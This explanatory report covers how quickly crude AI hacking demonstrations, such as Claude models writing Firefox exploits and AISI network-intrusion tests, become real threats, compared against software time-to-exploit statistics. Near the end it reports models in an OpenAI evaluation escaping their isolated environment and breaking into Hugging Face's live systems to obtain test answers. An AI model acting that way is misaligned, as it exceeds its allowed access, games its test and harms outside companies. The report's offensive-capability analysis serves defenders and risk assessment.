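# How quickly crude AI capability demonstrations become real-world threats

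## What happens between a first demonstration and real attacks

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox web browser into working attack code twice in several hundred attempts. The attempts cost about $4,000 in total, and the code worked only on a test system that lacked some of the browser's usual defences. Defenders then need an estimate of how long they have before attackers can do the same thing reliably against browsers that people use.

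A capability demonstration is a test result in which an AI system completes a dangerous task at least once. Estimates of the time from a demonstration to dependable misuse draw on security researchers' records of software attacks and on measurements of how fast AI models improve and spread. In the Firefox case, models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic thought this gap was unlikely to last very long, but gave no date.

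"Time to threat" is a loose phrase for what such an estimate measures, because a threat can begin at several points. Five events need separate dates:

- First success in a test: an AI system completes the task at least once, under whatever conditions the evaluators chose.
- Reliable success in a test: the system completes the task in a large share of attempts. Reliability means the share of attempts that succeed under stated conditions, for example 80%.
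- Availability to people who would misuse it: someone with harmful aims can obtain and run a system that has the ability.
- First recorded misuse: investigators publish evidence that somebody has used the ability in an attack, or in preparing one.
- Widespread misuse: many attackers use the ability, often enough to raise the number of incidents.

### How far apart the events fall

In the Firefox case, reliability came quickly. On 7 April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a rerun of the experiment with a newer Anthropic model, which produced working attack code 181 times, up from 2 about a month earlier. Measuring reliability also requires the number of attempts, but the increase is large on any plausible reading.

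Availability has been slower, and its timing depends on the level of ability. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers. On 22 May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) forecast that models of that level would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. The lesser ability of Opus 4.6 became widely available sooner, through an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February. The open-weight lag, meaning the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model matching it, was four months in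 this case. AISI used its own tasks and not the Firefox test, so the match is approximate.

Misuse began before the strongest models were widely available. On 11 May Google reported that a criminal group had used AI to build working attack code for a flaw unknown to the software's maker, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The group planned a mass campaign, but its own errors probably interfered. The flaw was in a system administration tool and had little in common with the Firefox flaws, so the case does not show when the ability demonstrated on Firefox was first misused. It is, however, a first recorded misuse of AI-built attack code, and it came well before Cheng and colleagues expected Mythos-level models to be common.

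Misuse became widespread in the autumn, and it took more ordinary skills. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were combining existing hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, and none of the weaknesses they used was new. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) had reported that experts did not yet see a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws. The two statements may not refer to quite the same thing. Still, a rise that began in September was publicly reported in late November, so anyone who dates misuse by when it was reported will place it too late.

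Sometimes the models tested go from consistent failure to consistent success with no crude stage in between. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI built with stronger security controls than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results show what the models were able to do, not what a member of the public could have done with them. A model of intermediate strength might have succeeded occasionally, but none of the models AISI tested showed the kind of unreliable success that could have served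 as a warning.

Availability doesn't immediately lead to great harm either. Epoch AI, a research group, describes an argument about Mythos Preview in which sceptics say that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is a fair objection to treating availability and widespread misuse as one event. It is weaker as reassurance, because smaller attacks and unreported ones could still have happened.

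### From a discovered flaw to an attack

Much of the vocabulary for these intervals comes from software security. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a defect in software that an attacker could use. Its known history starts when the software's developers, an outside researcher, an AI model or an attacker discovers it. Researchers who practise coordinated disclosure tell the software's maintainer first and the public after an agreed period. Carlini and colleagues, for instance, promise to publish details within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting a flaw. The maintainer confirms the report, writes a fix, called a patch, and releases it. A publicly disclosed flaw receives a CVE number, its identifier in an international list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures.

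The Firefox flaws followed this route. Opus 4.6 found the first one after twenty minutes of exploration. Anthropic's staff checked it on a separate machine and reported it to Mozilla, which develops Firefox, with a proposed patch. They went on to submit 112 reports. In triage, Mozilla identified 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. Most of the fixes reached users in Firefox 148.

A released patch protects only the people who install it. The patch gap is the period when a fix is public but many systems do not yet have it. This period can be dangerous because attackers, as well as users, learn about the flaw from the disclosure.

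A proof of concept is a demonstration that a flaw can be triggered. It may fall well short of a usable attack, because showing that a bug is reproducible or reachable is different, as Cheng and colleagues point out, from showing that someone could do harm with it. An exploit is working code that uses the flaw to gain something the attacker should not have, such as control of the machine. Exploitation in the wild is the use of a flaw against real systems without their owners' consent. Attackers may get only one attempt at a target, so buyers and sellers of exploits care a good deal about whether the code works every time.

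A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before it is publicly disclosed, and an n-day is one they use afterwards. AI developers often use "zero-day" more broadly, for any flaw the maintainer does not yet know about. When Anthropic writes that Claude found more than 500 zero-days, it means flaws that attackers may never have used.

These steps can happen in a different order. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) divides the life cycle of a vulnerability into seven dated events (discovery, report, acknowledgement, disclosure, public exploit, exploitation and patch). It allows the intervals between them to be negative, since exploitation can come before the patch or long after it. Time to exploit is the interval from disclosure, or from the patch, to the first known exploitation, depending on the source. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy measure it from the earliest of discovery,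 report and disclosure, and record the time since disclosure separately. These differences in definition are one reason published values range from a few days to most of a year.

To establish when a vulnerability was exploited, researchers rely on known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogues. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps the best-known one. According to SecurityWeek, CISA counts attempted attacks even if they fail, but excludes scanning, proofs of concept and exploit research. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives a daily estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit a published flaw within the next 30 days. In an example from GitHub (2024), a flaw has about a 90.5% chance of being exploited in that period, which puts it at the 95th percentile, meaning that 95% of other flaws are less likely to be exploited. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* covers the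 current version, the fifth.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation is

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a controlled test of whether an AI system can do something harmful. Evaluators pick tasks that stand in for the harm, build an environment where success is easy to recognise, give the model tools and a budget, and run it several times. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* included short puzzles in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden token. Mythos Preview solved the expert-level puzzles 73% of the time. AISI also ran it on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack on the network has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The network had no active defenders, and the test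 did not penalise the model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore declined to say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

Some evaluators report results as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. If a model succeeded in three of every ten attempts across many 20-hour tasks, its time horizon would be 20 hours at 30% reliability and shorter at 80%. The number of hours therefore means very little without the reliability.

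In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a success in such a test sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failure sets no upper bound, because better tools or further training might bring out an ability that the evaluators missed. They also doubt that evaluations can reliably predict what the next model will be able to do. Many safety plans assume that a milder "precursor" ability will appear first and leave time to act, but Barnett and Thiergart see little support for this assumption. The Zero Energy results lend their doubt some support, although results from a single test network cannot show how common such jumps are.

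### Why software flaws serve as the comparison

A crude AI capability is like a newly found security flaw in that a few people learn something harmful is possible before anyone can do it reliably. Defenders have time to prepare while someone turns it into a working tool and the tool reaches people who want to use it.

Software flaws are a better comparison than others because they are better documented. The database that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined in November 2026 held 418,263 CVE records and 3,758 identifiers with some evidence of exploitation. Fewer than one in a hundred published flaws therefore has any recorded exploitation, though the catalogues include only what their keepers noticed and chose to list. No record of AI-built attacks exists on this scale. Google's May 2026 case was the first confirmed instance of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit.

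The records are incomplete and often imprecise. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could date public disclosure for 98% of the exploited flaws but found dated evidence of a patch for only 15.7%, and most of their exploitation dates are the dates on which a catalogue listed the flaw. In their first measurement, one data collector had also mixed up two of the five events by recording the publication of exploit code as exploitation, which affected 40% of the exploitation dates. Correcting this error reduced the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86.

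The main difference is that a software flaw is a single defect that a patch can fix, while an AI capability is general and keeps improving. Mythos Preview wrote its 181 Firefox exploits for flaws that Mozilla had already patched, so users of the current version were safe from them. But the patches did not reduce the ability to write exploits, which the next model can apply to flaws in other programs. Carlini and colleagues add that they never trained Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy that also made the model better at repairing software, so a developer can hardly remove one skill and keep the other.

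The closest equivalent to a patch for a closed model is controlling access. The developer can monitor use, block requests, ban users or withdraw the model. AISI points out that nobody can do this for an open-weight model after its release, because copies are already on private machines and their owners can remove the safeguards. Records of past flaws are therefore a better guide to how quickly attackers act once they have a usable tool than to how quickly a poor tool becomes a good one. Estimating how quickly tools improve requires evidence about AI models themselves.

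### What the estimate is for

Developers use these estimates to decide how to release a model. Cheng and colleagues write that Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits was one of the main reasons for giving it to a limited group through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing critical software, instead of releasing it generally. A limited release gives maintainers a head start, but this helps only if it lasts long enough for them to patch their software. When Anthropic announced the programme, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, so a lead of a few weeks would have achieved little.

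The same estimate determines when safeguards need to be ready. In March, Anthropic wrote that it would have to consider further protections if a later model got past the exploitation barrier. By May, it had introduced a verification programme to let it block suspicious requests more aggressively without cutting off legitimate defenders.

Government agencies have to time their warnings, since a warning that comes years early tends to be forgotten and a late one is useless. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance told organisations to think in months rather than years. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) urged organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

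The patch gap is a major factor in how much of a demonstration evaluators choose to publish. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the testing firm Irregular reported that the model had found a flaw in a widely deployed database system and built an exploit for it. Irregular left out the technical details because some of the flaws the model had found might still be present in systems in use. Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic fingerprints of the documents on their unpatched findings and promised to release the documents once the disclosure process was over. Outsiders could then check that Anthropic already had the findings when the fingerprints were published.

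## Judging what a clumsy demonstration shows

Any estimate of when a capability will become a threat starts from a test result, so the evaluator first has to interpret that result correctly. This requires knowing how many attempts were made and how many succeeded, what each success cost, how much people helped, which defences the testers removed, what access the system had at the start, and whether it could detect its own success.

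The Firefox work of early 2026 is a good case because Anthropic reported most of these details. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found its 22 flaws in two weeks. According to Anthropic, that was more than all sources combined had found in any single month of 2025. The team then gave the model the flaws it had reported to Mozilla and asked it to write an exploit for each. An exploit passed only if it read and wrote a file on the target machine, as an attacker's would. The model produced two exploits in several hundred runs of this test, at a cost of about $4,000.

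Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* defines as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. The Firefox exploits cost about $2,000 per success, which an organised criminal group could easily afford. Finding a flaw cost roughly a tenth as much as exploiting one.

These figures are less precise than they look. If "several hundred" means 400, each run cost $10 and the success rate was 0.5%. But with only two successes, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.06% to 1.8%, which puts the cost per success between about $550 and $16,500. The rate is also an average over different flaws. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the chance of success on one fixed task from the average over a benchmark, which can differ widely. Perhaps both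 successes came from flaws that were unusually easy to exploit, in which case the model's chance was much higher than 0.5% on those and close to zero on the rest.

The removed defences matter more here than the arithmetic. Anthropic had switched off several protections in its test browser, most importantly the sandbox, which confines a web page's code so that a flaw in one part of the browser does limited damage. Ben Asher and colleagues write that Firefox's other layers of defence would have stopped these particular exploits, but that flaws which let an attacker out of the sandbox are "not unheard of". An attacker who already had such a flaw could have combined it with an exploit from Opus 4.6 to complete an attack.

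Two later AISI tests differ from the Firefox test on nearly every point. AISI gave Mythos Preview access to a simulated network, The Last Ones, and told it to attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra worked without human help on Zero Energy, the harder network, but that a setup error gave it a head start.

| | Firefox exploits (Opus 4.6) | The Last Ones (Mythos Preview) | Zero Energy (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
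|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 2 in several hundred | 3 in 10 | 12 in 12 |
| Cost | about $4,000 in all | up to 100 million tokens a run | about $50 for the quickest run |
| Access at the start | the flaws themselves | a way into the network | extra access from a setup error |
| Defences missing | sandbox and other browser protections | defenders, penalties for raising alarms | a security team |

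Small samples are a problem in the other tests too. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with any rate above about 74%.

Readers of a written report can easily miss how much human help an AI had and what access it started with. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) retested hacking puzzles from an earlier study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. People using 2025 chatbots had almost never solved the harder ones, even with eight hours. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved every puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and the person supervising it did little except deal with frozen processes. In one case, though, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same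 target, so its time and cost would have misled anyone who did not know that.

The value of a model's help also depends on who receives it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends naming the actor, what that actor already has, the bottleneck that the model removes, and the human work and physical limits that remain. The two Firefox exploits, for example, would have very different value for a state agency with its own sandbox escapes and a teenager with none.

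### Why a low success rate may not protect anyone

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then 1−(1−p)^k, which is about 87% when p = 2% and k = 100. At the rough Firefox figures of a 0.5% success rate and $10 a run, an attacker would have an even chance of getting an exploit after about 140 runs, or $1,400, and a 95% chance after about 600 runs, or $6,000.

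One success can be enough because an attacker can discard the failed exploits and reuse the one that works. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two independent runs solve it, to rule out lucky one-off results. This convention is sensible for comparing models but calls for caution in threat assessment, because an exploit found by luck works as well as any other.

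The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of test runs by METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, every run had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected under independence. In the extreme case, a model with a 2% average success rate always solves 2% of tasks and never solves the others, so a hundred tries at one task still have only a 2% chance of success. This correlation helps a defender who is worried about one particular flaw, but it helps much less against an attacker who can use any flaw. If the attacker tries a hundred different flaws, each with a 2% chance of being solvable, the chance that at least one works is back to 87%.

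Attackers also need an easy way to recognise success. If two exploits in a hundred work and nobody can tell which, the attacker has to test all hundred by hand. The Firefox test had an automatic check, and Ben Asher and colleagues say that Claude works best with a "task verifier", a trusted tool that confirms whether the output does what it should. Models are poor substitutes for such a tool. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1's stated confidence was higher than its actual success rate on all five benchmarks, which included simulated household and shopping tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models resubmit answers raised scores by 25 percentage points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9 points without it.

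In biology, checking a model's output can take days of laboratory work. CSIS describes researchers who used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that kill bacteria. They synthesised nearly 300, of which 16 were viable, or about 5%. That success rate was useful to a team with DNA synthesis and a screening laboratory, but it would have been of very little use to someone without them.

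### When a failed try ends the attempt

Other tasks are chains in which every step must succeed. An agent that gets a single pass at a 32-step task, the length of The Last Ones, will complete it about 3% of the time if it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and about 72% of the time if it succeeds at each step 99% of the time. A small improvement at each step can therefore turn a model that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds, and an evaluator who looks only at complete successes would have little warning.

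Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* separates hacking tasks by whether an agent can do all its searching for a solution offline. An agent can write an exploit on a copy of the target, where mistakes do no harm and a program can check the result. Breaking into a live network, moving between its machines, keeping access and taking data out all require some searching in the real environment, where one wrong action can alert the defenders, who remove the agent and may expose the whole operation. Heelan suggests watching a legal job with the same difficulty, keeping companies' live systems running, in which one mistake can also do permanent damage. If companies successfully sell agents that do this job using general-purpose models, those models are more likely to manage intrusions as well.

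Real intrusions allow something between a single try and unlimited tries. If an attacker can retry each failed step once without consequences, a step that works 90% of the time on the first try works 99% of the time overall, and the chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 3% to 72%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out how the odds depend, in general, on how much progress a failure erases. Suppose an agent must complete n steps, each with a small probability p of success, and can make B attempts at single steps in total. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of finishing is roughly Bp^n. If it keeps the steps it has completed, the chance is roughly (Bp)^n/n!, which grows much faster as B increases.

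Whether a failure erases an agent's progress affects what evaluators may conclude from a test with no successes. In an example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, an agent fails ten times at each of four steps, and evaluators want to be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task. These results support that conclusion for up to 169 attempts if a failure erases all progress, but for only 10 if progress survives. The calculation also assumes that the agent does no better in real use than in the test, which the test cannot establish.

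The risk of detection limits how much an attacker gains from repeated tries. Suppose each try has a 2% chance of success, and each failed try has a 10% chance of alerting the defenders and ending the attack. The attacker's total chance of success is at most about 17%, however many tries the budget allows, compared with 87% for a hundred tries with no risk of detection. But this limit applies to a single target. An attacker with thousands of possible targets can start again at each one, and being caught at one protects the rest only if the defenders share what they learned.

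Evaluators sometimes estimate a model's chance of completing a chain of steps by testing each step separately and multiplying the success rates, which is likely to give too high an answer. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to sequence them or recover from their own errors. Similarly, Zhao found in four experiments with two open reasoning models that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer inputs accounted for much of that effect, so it may reflect crowded instructions as much as long tasks.

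Chains also explain why a time horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. On that model, the 80% time horizon is about a third of the 50% one. According to Zhao, Ord has since concluded that the chance of failure probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that plotting success against task length can't establish whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. The factor of three is best treated as a rough guide.

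### How tests understate ability

A test may stop a model too early. Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) a model may use on each attempt. In March 2026 AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual on hacking tasks. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and about 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, so an attacker could afford the extra tokens.

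AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon on short hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that none could. Even 50 million tokens may be too few, since McFadyen and colleagues found that the scores of all ten models they examined on AISI's hacking tasks were still rising at that point.

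The budget for each run also changes the cost per success. Each success is expensive when the budget is very small, because almost no runs succeed, and when it is very large, because the evaluator pays for runs to continue long after they have gone wrong. AISI recommends calculating the cost per success at several budgets to find the lowest. The $2,000 figure for a Firefox exploit comes from one set-up, and a different budget per run might have lowered it.

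More tokens help on some tasks much more than on others. AISI found the largest gains where agents can check their own work, as in code, hacking and mathematics, and almost none on a set of medical questions. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared an offensive benchmark with a defensive one. Larger budgets raised success on the attacks, but on the defensive tasks the agents often used the extra budget for more searches after they had already missed the important clue. This evidence comes from only two benchmarks, but it suggests that a tight budget understates a model's ability to attack more than its ability to defend.

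Poor tooling can hide even more. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. With better tools from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Anyone who had forecast that such a gain would require a better model would have been wrong.

A failure also doesn't always measure the ability that the evaluators meant to test. AISI built a second network, Cooling Tower, around the systems that control industrial equipment, and Mythos Preview could not complete it. But the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result shows little about how it would have handled the industrial part.

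### How tests overstate the threat

Demonstrations most often leave out defenders, as was the case on both AISI networks. A model that is good at breaking in may not be good at staying hidden. Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra found a sharp rise in overall hacking ability, although the model's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. Its score for evading detection was 52%, compared with 51% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A test without detection therefore omits an ability that has hardly improved while measuring those that have improved fastest.

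Some developers include these conditions in their definitions of danger. OpenAI's highest level for hacking ability, "Critical", depends partly on whether a model can produce working zero-day exploits for many hardened, real-world critical systems with no human involved. The March Firefox result fell well short of that standard. Sperisen and colleagues want future evaluations to include active defenders, but they admit that such tests cost much more and that the results will depend on how good the defenders are.

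A demonstration on a narrow task can also mislead, because the task may be only one part of a longer job. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a series of practical steps, which suggests that writing the protocol was not the main obstacle.

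Models may also have seen the answers in training. Anthropic began its Firefox work by asking Opus 4.6 to reproduce old, published flaws, and it reproduced a high proportion of them. Ben Asher and colleagues did not know how far to trust this result, since some of the flaws could have been in the training data. They therefore searched the current version of Firefox for new flaws, which nobody could have described in advance.

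### Capability scores and risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that even well-designed capability tests cover only part of a risk assessment. A full assessment normally identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur, and estimates the harm if it does. A capability test identifies a hazard and supplies part of the estimate of how often it will occur. It does not show whether attackers will want to use the ability, which they say depends on whether it cuts attackers' costs, lets them operate on a larger scale, requires little expertise and gets past existing defences. The harm then depends on who adopts the ability, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many more people it enables to attack.

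Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information. Language models could write convincing phishing emails by late 2022, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group recorded a sudden fall in phishing that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. They infer that writing the emails was probably not what held the criminals back, though they allow for other explanations, including slow adoption.

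The main reason not to dismiss capability tests on these grounds is that they set a lower bound on what a model can do, as Barnett and Thiergart had described shortly before. That bound holds whatever attackers currently choose to do, and security measures must at a minimum guard against what a model has already done. Barnett and Thiergart add that a test can also give some reassurance about misuse, but only if the evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out what a model can do. This is very hard once a model's weights are public, because attackers can then work with the same model and much the same tools.

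The two positions are compatible. A demonstration can set a lower bound on ability without setting one on harm, and Barnett and Thiergart themselves say it is unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another. Lukošiūtė and Swanda are right that a success rate does not translate directly into a forecast of attacks. Their conclusion that chatbots posed only a moderate risk as assistants to hackers is less convincing now, because it was based on models that answered questions. Sperisen and colleagues found that by April 2026 anyone able to install Claude Code could solve puzzles that had defeated technically trained people the year before. Expertise, one of the four barriers to adoption, had become much less of an obstacle.

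In at least one case, the gap between tests and real systems was also smaller than the critique might suggest. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get answers to the test. The case shows that an ability under evaluation worked against a real company. It is not evidence about adoption, because no attacker had chosen to use the ability.

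The four adoption factors give a mixed picture for the Firefox exploits. The $2,000 cost was no great obstacle, and the model did most of the work itself. But Anthropic had removed defences for the demonstration, so the exploits did not show a way past them, and an attacker would still have needed a way out of the sandbox. In March 2026, the lack of a sandbox escape protected Firefox users better than the model's low success rate, which a newer model raised sharply within about a month.

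## How long software flaws take to be exploited

Analysts measure how quickly attackers exploit a flaw by its "time to exploit", counted from either the flaw's disclosure or its patch. Estimates vary widely. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, estimates that in 2025 exploitation began an average of seven days before the patch. The Zero Day Clock, a public tracking website, gives a median of 0 days. CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, calculated a median of 298 days in November 2026.

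### Three answers to one question

All three figures can be right, because they describe different intervals for different sets of flaws.

| | Mandiant | Zero Day Clock | CIRCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | mean of about −7 days | median of 0 days | median of 298 days |
| Clock starts | release of the patch | public disclosure | public disclosure |
| Clock stops | first known exploitation | first known exploitation | earliest dated evidence, usually a catalogue listing |
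| Flaws included | exploited flaws from 2025, including zero-days | exploited flaws, including zero-days | 2,389 flaws of any age, with evidence of exploitation dated after disclosure |

The Mandiant figure comes from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the firm's annual review. The summary calls the figure an estimate and gives no sample size. Kutscher takes it to mean that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". That may be true, but a negative mean doesn't establish it, because a few very early exploits can pull the mean down. For example, one flaw exploited 100 days before its patch and five first exploited 20 days after theirs average to zero.

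A median of 0 days means that for at least half of the flaws, the first known attack came on or before the day of disclosure. It doesn't measure how long the others took. VulnCheck, a company that keeps its own catalogue of exploited flaws, reports that about 29% of the flaws it first recorded as exploited in 2025 had been attacked on or before the day their CVE record appeared, up from about 24% in 2024. That is below the 50% that a median of 0 requires, so the two trackers must be selecting or dating flaws differently. VulnCheck's group includes old flaws that attackers only began exploiting in 2025, which lowers its share.

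The CIRCL median leaves out 69 flaws with evidence of exploitation before disclosure, but including so few would barely change it. Most of the gap between CIRCL and the others comes from the age of the flaws and the use of catalogue dates. The middle half of CIRCL's intervals runs from 28 days to 1,317 days (about 3.6 years).

All three measures count only flaws that somebody eventually exploited, which are a very small minority of published flaws. They therefore don't give the probability that attackers will use a newly published flaw within a given time, and a median of 0 days doesn't mean that a typical new flaw is already under attack.

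### Zero-days and n-days in one average

Mandiant's average times to exploitation are the most widely quoted. Duo's *Time-to-Exploit* lists them as 63 days for 2018 to 2019, 44 days for 2020 to early 2021, and 32 days for 2021 and 2022. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives 5 days for 2023, and its later article *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025.

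The series averages zero-days, which count as negative numbers, with n-days, which count as positive ones, so the average can fall when the share of zero-days rises, even if no attacker becomes faster. Suppose attackers always exploit zero-days 30 days before the patch and n-days 60 days after it. The average is then +6 days if 60% of exploited flaws are zero-days and −7.5 days if 75% are.

Something like this seems to have partly happened. Zero-days made up 62% of the 246 flaws in Mandiant's 2021–22 sample and 70% of the 138 flaws in its 2023 sample. Help Net Security mentions better detection of zero-days and a higher success rate in exploiting them as possible reasons. Better detection would lower the average time to exploitation even if attackers did nothing differently.

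But a change in the mix cannot explain the whole decline, because the share of zero-days barely changed as the average fell from 44 days to 32. The share may not have changed much after 2023 either. Google Cloud counted 90 zero-days in 2025, about 71% of the 127 exploited flaws in Google's total for that year.

Recorded exploit times also depend on how analysts define a zero-day. Mandiant defines it as a flaw exploited before a patch is available, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum. Other analysts count from public disclosure. If a researcher publishes a flaw on Monday, attackers use it on Wednesday and the patch arrives on Friday, Mandiant records a zero-day with a time to exploit of −2 days, while an analyst who counts from disclosure records an n-day with a time of +2 days.

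Of the 93 n-days in Mandiant's 2021–22 sample, attackers exploited 29 (31%) within a month of disclosure and 23 (25%) only after more than six months. Of the 41 n-days of 2023, attackers exploited 12% within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant: 70% of Exploited Vulnerabilities in 2023 Were Zero-Days*. They had exploited nearly all of them within six months. Exploitation of n-days probably did get faster between the two periods, because the rise from 31% to 56% within a month is likely too large to be chance, despite the small samples.

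Exploitation did not always get faster. Mandiant found that attackers exploited 41% of n-days "within weeks" of disclosure in 2020 and early 2021, compared with 44% within two months in 2021 and 2022. It concluded that the time to exploit n-days may have increased slightly, even as the overall average fell by 12 days.

Attackers were often slow to exploit older n-days. In an analysis Mandiant published in 2020, 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to be exploited. The WannaCry ransomware spread around the world on 12 May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. That is the time to a mass attack, and someone may well have used the flaw earlier, since the exploit was widely attributed to the US National Security Agency and had leaked online in April.

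Zero-days can stay secret for much longer than Mandiant's averages suggest. According to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's summary, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched data from 11 million computers for past attacks and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. The attacks began between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. This average runs from the first attack to disclosure, so it does not measure how long flaws take to be exploited.

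The n-day figures are the better comparison for estimating when an AI capability will become a threat. They measure how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after it is disclosed, and an evaluator who publishes a crude result similarly wants to know how long attackers will take after publication. The zero-day figures suggest that attackers may already have the ability before anyone publishes a demonstration of it.

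### Averages that depend on a few flaws

Times to exploit vary widely, and a few slow cases can dominate the mean. Householder and colleagues (2020) studied 75,807 CVE records, of which 3,164 had public exploit code. Half of that code appeared within 2 days, but the mean was 91 days, so the slower half must have taken at least 180 days on average. Defenders therefore usually have less time than the three months implied by the mean, although the median alone would make publication of exploit code look almost immediate.

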